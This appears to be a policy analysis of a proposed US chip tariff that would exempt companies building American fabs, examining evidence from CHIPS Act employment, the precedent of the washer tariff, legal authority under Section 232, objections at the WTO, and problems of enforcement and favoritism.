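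The credit also complicates the dispute over who paid for TSMC's latest phase. *Trump Puts Lutnick onstage as China Chip Controversy Shadows TSMC Groundbreaking* (The Independent, 2026) attributes the funding to the CHIPS Act, but IBTimes UK reports that the company's grant was for an earlier plan of three fabs. The new phase could still benefit from the act through the tax credit, at the higher rate that Trump signed into law.

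Erten and colleagues made the most careful attempt to measure one of these causes. They first compared changes in chip employment in counties that already had chip facilities with those in counties that had other high-tech industries, and found a gain of 110 chip jobs per county. They then compared counties that had fabs with counties that had only other chip facilities, since fabs were due to receive most of the money, and found a gain of 180. Scaled up nationwide, each estimate comes to roughly 15,000 or 16,000 jobs.

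The gains began around June 2021, when the Senate passed a forerunner of the act, more than a year before it became law. Companies apparently hired in anticipation of the subsidies. They could also respond to the threat of tariffs, so the lack of a broad chip tariff does not rule out an effect.

The second comparison is more convincing. A surge in demand for chips would raise employment in all chip counties, which could make the first comparison overstate the effect of the subsidies. Comparing two groups of chip counties removes only part of that problem, because the global chip shortage of 2021 may have led fabs in particular to hire.

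NBER's *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act* measures the effect of the CHIPS Act on jobs but does not estimate how much investment the tariff threats caused. No published study seems to separate the effects of the Act from those of the threats. According to the paper, national chip employment stayed between 200,000 and 205,000 through 2024 and then fell to about 190,000 by early 2025. That was too early for the tariff threats to have had much effect in either direction.

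Japan attracted a TSMC fab with subsidies and without threatening a tariff. TSMC announced the fab in 2021 and began production there in late 2024, about the same time as at its first Arizona fab, though the Japanese fab makes older chips.

Trump's account fits the Korean memory makers less well. Samsung and SK hynix face the same tariff threat as TSMC, demand for their chips is just as strong, and they could also use the tax credit, yet neither has committed to a memory fab in the United States. The threat may still work once the administration sets a rate and a date, but so far it has not outweighed the cost advantages of their Korean sites.

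### What happened with washing machines

In 2018 Trump taxed imported washing machines, and Samsung and LG opened American plants. The tariff applied to nearly all countries and, like the proposed chip allowance, depended on quantity. It started at 20% on the first 1.2 million machines imported each year and 50% on the rest.

Flaaen, Hortaçsu and Tintelnot (2020), in *The Production Relocation and Price Effects of US Trade Policy*, measured the washer tariff's effect on retail prices by comparing washers with other household appliances that the tariff did not cover. This removes the effect of changes common to all appliances, such as higher steel costs after Trump put a tariff on steel too.

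The price of washers rose by nearly 12%. Dryer prices rose by a similar amount, although the tariff did not cover dryers. Shops often sell the two as a pair at the same price, so manufacturers could spread the increase over both. American brands also raised their prices, although they owed no duty on machines they made at home. Together, these increases cost consumers more than the tariff alone would have added to the cost of imports.

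Flaaen and colleagues estimated that buyers paid about $1.5 billion more a year, while the Treasury collected about $82 million in duty. Samsung, LG and their American rival Whirlpool added about 1,800 jobs. Subtracting the duty leaves a cost to consumers of roughly $815,000 a year per job.

The United States had earlier imposed duties, in 2012 and 2016, on washers from particular countries, including South Korea and China. Manufacturers moved production to countries the duties did not cover, and American prices fell or barely changed. Only the later, nearly global tariff coincided with new American plants. A chip tariff capped at 15% for some exporters but much higher for others could likewise lead companies to add capacity in Europe or Japan instead of the United States.

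The case does support one part of Trump's argument, that a credible threat of tariffs can be enough to bring a factory. Samsung and LG both announced their plants in 2017, before the tariff began but after years of trade disputes over washers.

But an advanced chip fab costs far more than a washer plant and opens years after the tariff threat. Samsung planned to spend $380 million on its washer plant in South Carolina and began production about six months after announcing it, because it moved into an existing factory. Washers are also bulky, so it is cheaper to build them near their buyers, while chips are small enough to fly around the world at little cost.

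Prices could respond differently too. Most buyers get chips only inside other products, so the cost of a chip tariff would spread across phones, cars and cloud services and be harder to measure. Jobs are also a less useful measure for chips. The White House projects 10,000 permanent jobs from TSMC's new facilities. Even if all of them came from the latest $100 billion, that would be $10 million of investment per job, compared with about $400,000 at Samsung's washer plant. The stronger case for American fabs is that they would keep running if a war cut off Taiwan, a benefit with no equivalent in the washer study.

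### The 40% goal

Lutnick has described at least three different 40% goals. In January 2026 he wanted 40% of Taiwan's entire chip supply chain to move to the United States. In February his goal was a "40% market share in leading-edge semiconductor manufacturing" by the time the administration leaves office, according to Newsmax's *Taiwan* (2026). The Independent reported that in December he said less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips Americans use were American-made when Trump took office, and that the share was heading to 40% and then 50%.

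These goals differ greatly in size. If the world made 100 million advanced chips a year and Americans used 50 million, 40% of American use would be 20 million chips, while 40% of world production would be 40 million. Moving 40% of Taiwan's supply chain would be even harder, because it includes older chips, packaging, chemicals and hundreds of small suppliers.

Taiwan has rejected the January version. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said in February that she had told Washington it was "impossible", because Taiwan had built its network of suppliers over decades and could not relocate it. She offered to help the United States develop a similar cluster but ruled out moving Taiwan's science parks. In 2025, Taiwan also turned down Lutnick's proposal to split chip production equally between the two countries.

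Cheng also said that capacity in Taiwan would keep growing, which makes any 40% share harder to reach. To have 40% of the two countries' combined capacity, the United States would need two-thirds as much as Taiwan. If Taiwan had 90 units of capacity and the United States had 10, American capacity would have to grow sixfold, to 60. If Taiwan expanded to 120, the United States would need 80.

Taiwan also has a strategic reason to refuse. Many Taiwanese see the island's chip industry as a "silicon shield" because US dependence on it gives the United States more reason to defend Taiwan. Lutnick sees that dependence as a reason to move some chipmaking elsewhere. "You can't have all semiconductor manufacturing 80 miles from China," he said in February.

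The December version is the easiest to come close to, but the United States probably won't do so by January 2029, when Trump's term ends. Before he took office, companies had already announced most of the advanced fabs that could be running by that date. If the American share rises sharply in the next two years, the increase will mainly reflect those earlier decisions.

### Workers, suppliers, power and time

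Tariffs can make an American fab more profitable, but they do not train the workers needed to build and run it. Karsten and Koslosky of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology report that projects in Arizona and Ohio ran late and over budget because of a shortage of skilled tradespeople, especially electricians and pipefitters with cleanroom experience. They warn that these workers may disperse when the current fabs are finished, so the next round of construction could face the same shortage.

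Running the fabs takes different skills. The industry was short of about 13,000 workers in 2022, including 7,000 engineers. Forecasts of how many more workers it will need by the early 2030s range from 70,000 to 120,000. An engineer from another industry typically needs one or two years of extra training. International students earned six in ten of the relevant advanced degrees at American universities in 2024, so the administration's immigration restrictions work against its factory policy.

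Training more people helps only if they can find chipmaking jobs and want them. More than 900 people completed a ten-day technician course in Arizona, but many of the graduates surveyed were still looking for work because employers had slowed hiring. Philip Wong, a Stanford professor and former chief scientist of TSMC, found that only 17% of his former doctoral students worked for companies that make chips, according to The Business Times' *Why Trump's tech dreams are quietly crumbling*. Most had gone to companies that design or use chips, or had left the field.

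American fabs import many of their machines, chemicals and parts, so tariffs on those goods raise the cost of the factories that the policy is meant to attract. SEMI (2026) has asked the government to preserve access to critical inputs and to avoid charging overlapping tariffs on the same product. Tariff relief for a chipmaker's own imports would help, but its local suppliers may still pay tariffs on the materials they import.

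Fabs also need a lot of power. A large one can draw 100 megawatts around the clock, and even a brief interruption can ruin the wafers being processed. The AI boom makes American fabs attractive, but it also makes them harder to build because new data centers need grid connections and electricians at the same time.

A fab takes years to build, even with enough workers and power. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production, and its second will take nearly five. Samsung announced its plant in Taylor, Texas, in November 2021 and expects commercial production in 2027. At TSMC's pace, a fab first planned in response to the January 2025 threat would reach volume production around the middle of 2029. Experienced crews could build faster, especially on a site that already has roads, power and suppliers, but few fabs planned in response to the threat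 are likely to produce chips while Trump is in office.

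## Could the government lawfully grant and police these exemptions?

A broad chip tariff would be easier to defend in court than the emergency tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in February 2026. The legality of the exemption is less certain, because courts have said little about tariff relief that officials grant to one company and refuse to another. Enforcement may be the larger problem, since the Commerce Department would have to track progress on planned fabs and recover money if companies never build them.

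### The power to "adjust" imports

If the commerce secretary finds a threat and the president agrees, the U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties* lets the president decide what action "must be taken to adjust the imports of the article and its derivatives". He doesn't have to follow the secretary's recommendations.

The Supreme Court first considered how far this power goes in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG, Inc.* (1976). President Gerald Ford had raised the license fees on imported oil, and eight states, ten utility companies and a congressman sued. They accepted that a president could cap imports with a quota but argued that he could not charge fees on them. The Court ruled unanimously for the government, reasoning that Congress had let presidents respond to the circumstances of imports as well as their quantity, and that a quota cannot solve every such problem. But it called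 the ruling "limited" and said it did not cover every action with "even a remote impact on imports".

The chip plan that Politico described would combine a quota, in the form of a duty-free allowance, with a charge on imports beyond it. Both act directly on imports, but the conditions for getting the allowance could be more open to legal challenge. In 1980 a federal judge blocked President Jimmy Carter's oil import fee because Carter had designed it to raise the price of all gasoline, including gasoline made from American oil. A requirement to build a chip factory is at least connected to dependence on foreign chips, but a demand for lower prices or for a government stake in the company would be harder to defend as a way of adjusting imports.

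### Why the February ruling left Section 232 standing

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held by a six-justice majority that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. Trump had relied on the act's power to "regulate" imports. Chief Justice John Roberts contrasted that power with Section 232, which lets a president take the action he "deems necessary" to adjust imports. Section 232's opening subsection also refers to duties, so Roberts found it natural to read the rest of the section as allowing them. He declined to extend *Algonquin* and would not speculate about tariffs under other laws.

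In the ruling, Roberts wrote for the majority that Congress grants tariff power "clearly and with careful constraints", which could still help a challenger. The main constraints in Section 232 are the secretary's finding, a set of deadlines and the link to national security. If a president can treat the deadlines loosely and call almost any product a derivative of a chip, those constraints have little force. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm* counts the scope of Section 232 among the questions the ruling did not settle.

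The 2026 lawsuit most clearly relevant to chips challenges how customs officers calculate a Section 232 tariff, not the president's power to impose one. Express Fasteners, an Illinois importer, told the US Court of International Trade that customs had long charged the steel tariff only on the steel in a screw. Customs then began charging 50% on the screw's whole value, including machining, according to International Trade Insights' *Fastener Importer Disputes CBP's Valuation Methodology for Section 232 Tariffs* (2026). The company argues that customs broke the law on valuing imports and made the change through an informal memo without asking for public comment, the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported in *Importers Should Act to Preserve Right to Refund of Section 232 Tariffs*.

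A laptop raises the same question on a larger scale, because its chips may make up only a fifth of its price. Trump could avoid a similar lawsuit by stating in the proclamation whether the tariff applies to the chips or the whole device. Otherwise, officials might have to testify under oath. In April 2026 the trade court ordered customs and the Commerce Department to give depositions in an importer's suit for refunds of Section 232 tariffs, according to International Trade Insights' *Section 232 exclusions*.

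### The deadlines

The secretary has 270 days to finish an investigation. The president then has 90 days to decide what to do and another 15 to carry it out. Trump met both of his deadlines with phase one, which took effect 24 days after Lutnick sent him the report. Phase two would come long after those deadlines had passed.

Importers of Turkish steel raised this problem when Trump increased the tariff on their goods in August 2018, five months after he announced the first steel tariffs. The trade court ruled that he needed a new investigation. The Federal Circuit reversed that decision by two votes to one in *Transpacific Steel LLC v. United States* (2021). It held that the deadlines apply to the president's overall plan, and that he may add new burdens later if the plan provided for adjustments. In *PrimeSource Building Products, Inc. v. United States* (2023), the court allowed him to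 add derivative products, such as steel nails, in the same way.

The January chip proclamation seems to have been written with these rulings in mind, since its Federal Register text claims authority for "a plan of action, with adjustments over time". But the appeals court left open whether a finding could become too stale to support a new tariff. The table compares the delays, assuming for illustration that phase two starts in January 2027.

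| Tariff | Commerce's finding | Later step | Gap | Appeals court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish steel | January 2018 | August 2018 | 7 months | Upheld |
| Steel derivatives | January 2018 | January 2020 | 2 years | Upheld |
| Cars | February 2019 | March 2025 | 6 years | No known ruling |
| Chips, phase two | December 2025 | January 2027 | 13 months | Not yet challenged |

By that measure, a chip tariff in early 2027 would not be unusually late. But the AI chip market changes faster than the steel market, so a challenger could argue that a chip finding becomes outdated sooner.

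### The 180-day clause

A separate clause applies when the president chooses to negotiate an agreement that limits imports. If he has no such agreement after 180 days, or has one that is not working, he "shall" take whatever other action he considers necessary. If he decides to do nothing more, he must publish his reasons in the Federal Register. Under Trump's proclamation, he "may" take further action. The 180 days ended on 13 July 2026, and it is unclear whether he published reasons for waiting.

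Opponents of phase two could argue that the clause gave Trump a choice between acting and explaining, and that he lost the power to act if he did neither, so he would need a new investigation. But in the Transpacific ruling, the Federal Circuit read the clause as a way to keep negotiations "from turning into inaction", and it noted that courts do not usually take away an official's power for missing a deadline unless Congress has specified that penalty. On this reading, the end of the 180 days gave Trump a reason to impose phase two. Lower courts would probably agree, because the ruling binds the trade court. The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in 2022 and could still disagree with it.

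A challenger could also draw arguments from the clause's wording. The clause refers to an agreement that "limits or restricts" imports, while the memorandum with Taiwan mainly promises lower duties in return for investment. If the memorandum does not qualify, Trump can say that his talks with Taiwan produced no such agreement. If it does, he might have to declare it ineffective before taxing Taiwanese chips, which would be awkward for officials who present it as a success.

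The clause also lets the president adjust imports of "such article" but omits the words "and its derivatives", which appear earlier in the section. A laptop importer could argue that the clause doesn't cover laptops. The government would reply that Lutnick investigated derivative products along with chips, so his finding covers them directly. Section 232 does not define a derivative, and a court might accept a server as one more readily than a washing machine with a few cheap chips in it.

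### Relief for one company at a time

Trump has not set out a legal basis for exempting individual chip companies. His January proclamation let officials use his Section 232 powers to carry it out, but it mentioned the offset program only as something he might consider. Commerce would probably need a new proclamation to run the program. The medicine tariff is the likely template. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Pharma Tariffs Under Section 232 Come with Significant Carveouts* (2026) explains that Trump gave Lutnick broad authority to make and enforce arrangements with individual drug companies.

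The government has some precedent for these exemptions. President Dwight Eisenhower's 1959 oil program, under an earlier version of the same law, divided import quotas among refiners. In 1965, in a deal much like the current plan, officials let Phillips Petroleum ship gasoline from Puerto Rico to the mainland in return for building a petrochemical complex on the island. In Algonquin, everyone accepted that oil quotas were lawful, but the Court did not have to consider how the government had divided them among companies.

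A challenger would answer that Section 232 is about articles, regardless of who imports them. Congress has written rules for sharing out imports elsewhere. A law on sudden import surges lets the president auction import licenses, as the U.S. Code's *19 USC 2253* states, but Section 232 contains nothing similar. It is also hard to see why a chip from one Taiwanese company threatens national security when an identical chip from another does not. The government's best reply is that the threat comes from dependence, and that a company building American fabs reduces that dependence, so its imports arrive under different circumstances. This reply is more convincing for a fab under construction than for one that has only been announced.

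A company that Commerce turned down could also claim unequal treatment under the Constitution. The trade court accepted that argument in the Turkish steel case because the government had not justified singling out Turkey, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Circuit Examines the Scope of Presidential Tariff Authority*. The appeals court reversed that ruling too, holding that the president needed only a rational reason. Rewarding companies that build fabs would easily pass that test.

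### Who could sue

Importers that pay the duty have the clearest right to sue. In May 2026 the trade court dismissed claims by more than 20 states against another of Trump's tariffs because they had not shown that they imported the taxed goods or suffered any other real harm. Washington State, which had imported some of the goods, won its case, as did two companies, according to Carolina Journal's *Court rejects Trump tariffs, dismisses claims from NC and most states*. A cloud company that pays more for servers could face the same obstacle if its supplier is the importer.

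A chipmaker denied an exemption would probably do better to challenge Commerce's decision than the finding behind the tariff. In 2021 the trade court declined to review Commerce's steel report as an agency decision, according to Global Trade Relations (2021). But it does review how the department handles individual requests. In 2020 it told Commerce to reconsider denying steel exclusions to JSW Steel, an Indian-owned manufacturer with American plants, because the department had not explained the denial.

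A company that sued over a rival's exemption might gain little by winning. The challengers in Algonquin also complained that exemptions from the oil fee varied by region. The Supreme Court did not decide that point, but it noted that the remedy would be to remove the regional differences and leave the fee in place. Likewise, a chipmaker that proved a rival's exemption unlawful might only make the rival pay the tariff, without reducing its own. Companies therefore have more reason to lobby for their own exemption than to sue over someone else's.

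### Objections at the World Trade Organization

The exemption would also conflict with the ordinary rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Members must generally apply the same tariffs to all other members' goods, and the United States agreed in the 1990s to remove its tariffs on chips and most computers.

The closest precedent is a Canadian scheme that let certain carmakers import cars duty-free if they also made cars in Canada. Japan and the European Union complained, and the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against Canada in 2000. The exemption in practice favored the countries where the chosen companies had their other factories, even though it was not limited to cars from particular countries. A large allowance for TSMC would favor Taiwan in the same way, even if companies from every country could apply.

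The United States responds that WTO rules allow a country to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, and that each country judges this for itself. WTO panels rejected that argument in December 2022, in cases over the Section 232 steel and aluminum tariffs. They held that the part of the exception at issue applies only in wartime or another emergency in international relations. The Biden administration rejected the rulings and appealed to the Appellate Body. The United States had blocked new appointments to that body, leaving it unable to hear cases since 2019, so the rulings never became binding.

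The United States has a better security case for chips than for steel, because so many advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims. But it may never have to win that case, because it could appeal a ruling on chips in the same way. The practical risk is therefore that other countries retaliate without waiting for permission. The main chip exporters other than China have negotiated their own terms, and a formal complaint could put those terms at risk.

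### Checking the fabs and tracing the chips

Jacobs said in February that the administration did not want the exemption to look like a "giveaway" to TSMC, but Commerce has still not published rules for checking whether a chipmaker has earned its allowance.

To verify planned capacity, officials would want evidence that is expensive to fake, such as power contracts and deposits on chipmaking machines. The machines matter most because they determine how many wafers a fab can process. But the same fab finishes fewer wafers when it makes more complex chips, which pass through the machines more times. Commerce would therefore have to record which chips the company planned to make before it could compare the plan with the result.

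Officials would then have to set a deadline for each stage of construction and decide which delays to excuse. Commerce has some experience with this from the CHIPS Act grants. Once a fab opened, auditors could compare its production records with its sales and its purchases of blank wafers. They would need to do this every year if the allowance depended on output.

Tracing chips inside imported goods would be a new task. Under phase one, importers claim an exemption according to how they will use the chip. Under phase two, they would also have to show who made it, because each allowance would belong to one chipmaker. A customs officer cannot check this by looking at a sealed laptop. Each chipmaker could report how much of its allowance it had assigned to each importer, and customs could match those reports against the importers' claims. This would reveal when two importers had used the same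 part of an allowance, but not when a chipmaker had overstated its capacity.

Recovering the duty after a company cancels a fab would be harder still. Customs usually settles the final duty on a shipment within about a year, and after that it generally cannot charge more unless the importer broke the law. If a chipmaker canceled in the third year of construction, the importers, many of them computer makers that had done nothing wrong, would already have sold the goods. Commerce would need a promise of repayment from the chipmaker itself, preferably backed by a bank guarantee.

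The hypothetical company that planned a fab for 30,000 wafers a month would save $1.35 billion a year at a 15% tariff, so full repayment after three years would be about $4 billion. Under rules like those for medicines, the company could keep all of that even if it had simply changed its mind about building. If it had to repay everything without interest, the relief would amount to a free loan. Commerce could instead let a company keep part of the relief for each stage it finished, which would protect one that had spent billions on a real project before a slump.

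### What happened with steel exclusions

Case-by-case relief from Section 232 tariffs has a poor record. From 2018, Commerce let companies request exclusions from the steel and aluminum tariffs for products that American mills could not supply. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2020 that companies had filed more than 106,000 requests by November 2019. Commerce missed its own deadlines on about three-quarters of its decisions and took more than a year to make 841 of them. It approved two-thirds of the requests, most often when no American producer objected.

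In 2019, Commerce's inspector general warned that unrecorded contacts between officials and interested companies created an appearance of improper influence. A 2021 audit by the same office found that the department's decisions were not transparent and rested on incomplete and inaccurate information. Trump closed the process to new requests in February 2025.

These audits show that companies had an opportunity to gain favors, but they do not measure how much political connections helped. Better evidence comes from the separate exclusions from Trump's first tariffs on Chinese goods. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee, Megginson and Salas found that companies that had given more money to Republican politicians were more likely to win exclusions, while those that had given to Democrats were less likely. Company size would not explain why donations to the two parties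 had opposite effects, even though large companies donate more and can afford better lawyers.

Chip tariff exemptions would involve far fewer applicants, perhaps a few dozen, so officials could study each plan properly. But each decision could be worth billions of dollars, so companies would have much more reason to seek influence, and those best placed to do so already meet the president.

There is still a good case for giving officials some discretion. Companies can exploit a rigid formula, for example by building a cheap plant that counts as much as an advanced fab. Officials with discretion could refuse such a plan, or favor a type of chip that the military needs. They might also get more from a company by bargaining than by publishing fixed terms, which the company could meet with the smallest qualifying project. Publishing each agreement afterward would make favoritism easier to detect,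 but it would somewhat weaken the government's bargaining position, because the next company would ask for the same terms.

### What the new Congress could change

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Section 232 gives them little direct power over a chip tariff. Its procedure for disapproving a president's action covers only oil. Congress added that procedure in April 1980, and two months later it passed a separate law to end Carter's oil import fee, overriding his veto with two-thirds of each house. To override a Trump veto, Democrats would need many Republican votes.

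Congress could do more about disclosure. Commerce must publish the unclassified parts of its chip report in the Federal Register, but had not done so by late January 2026, Okun noted. Without Trump's signature, House and Senate committees could subpoena the report and any agreements with chipmakers, and ask the Government Accountability Office to audit the exemptions from the start. Congress could also put reporting rules in a spending bill, which Trump would find harder to veto than a repeal of the tariff.

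Even if Congress passed a law requiring disclosure, the documents might not come out quickly. In December 2019 a spending law required Commerce's Section 232 report on car imports to be released within 30 days. Trump signed the law but withheld the report, citing executive privilege. Commerce released it only in July 2021, after he had left office.
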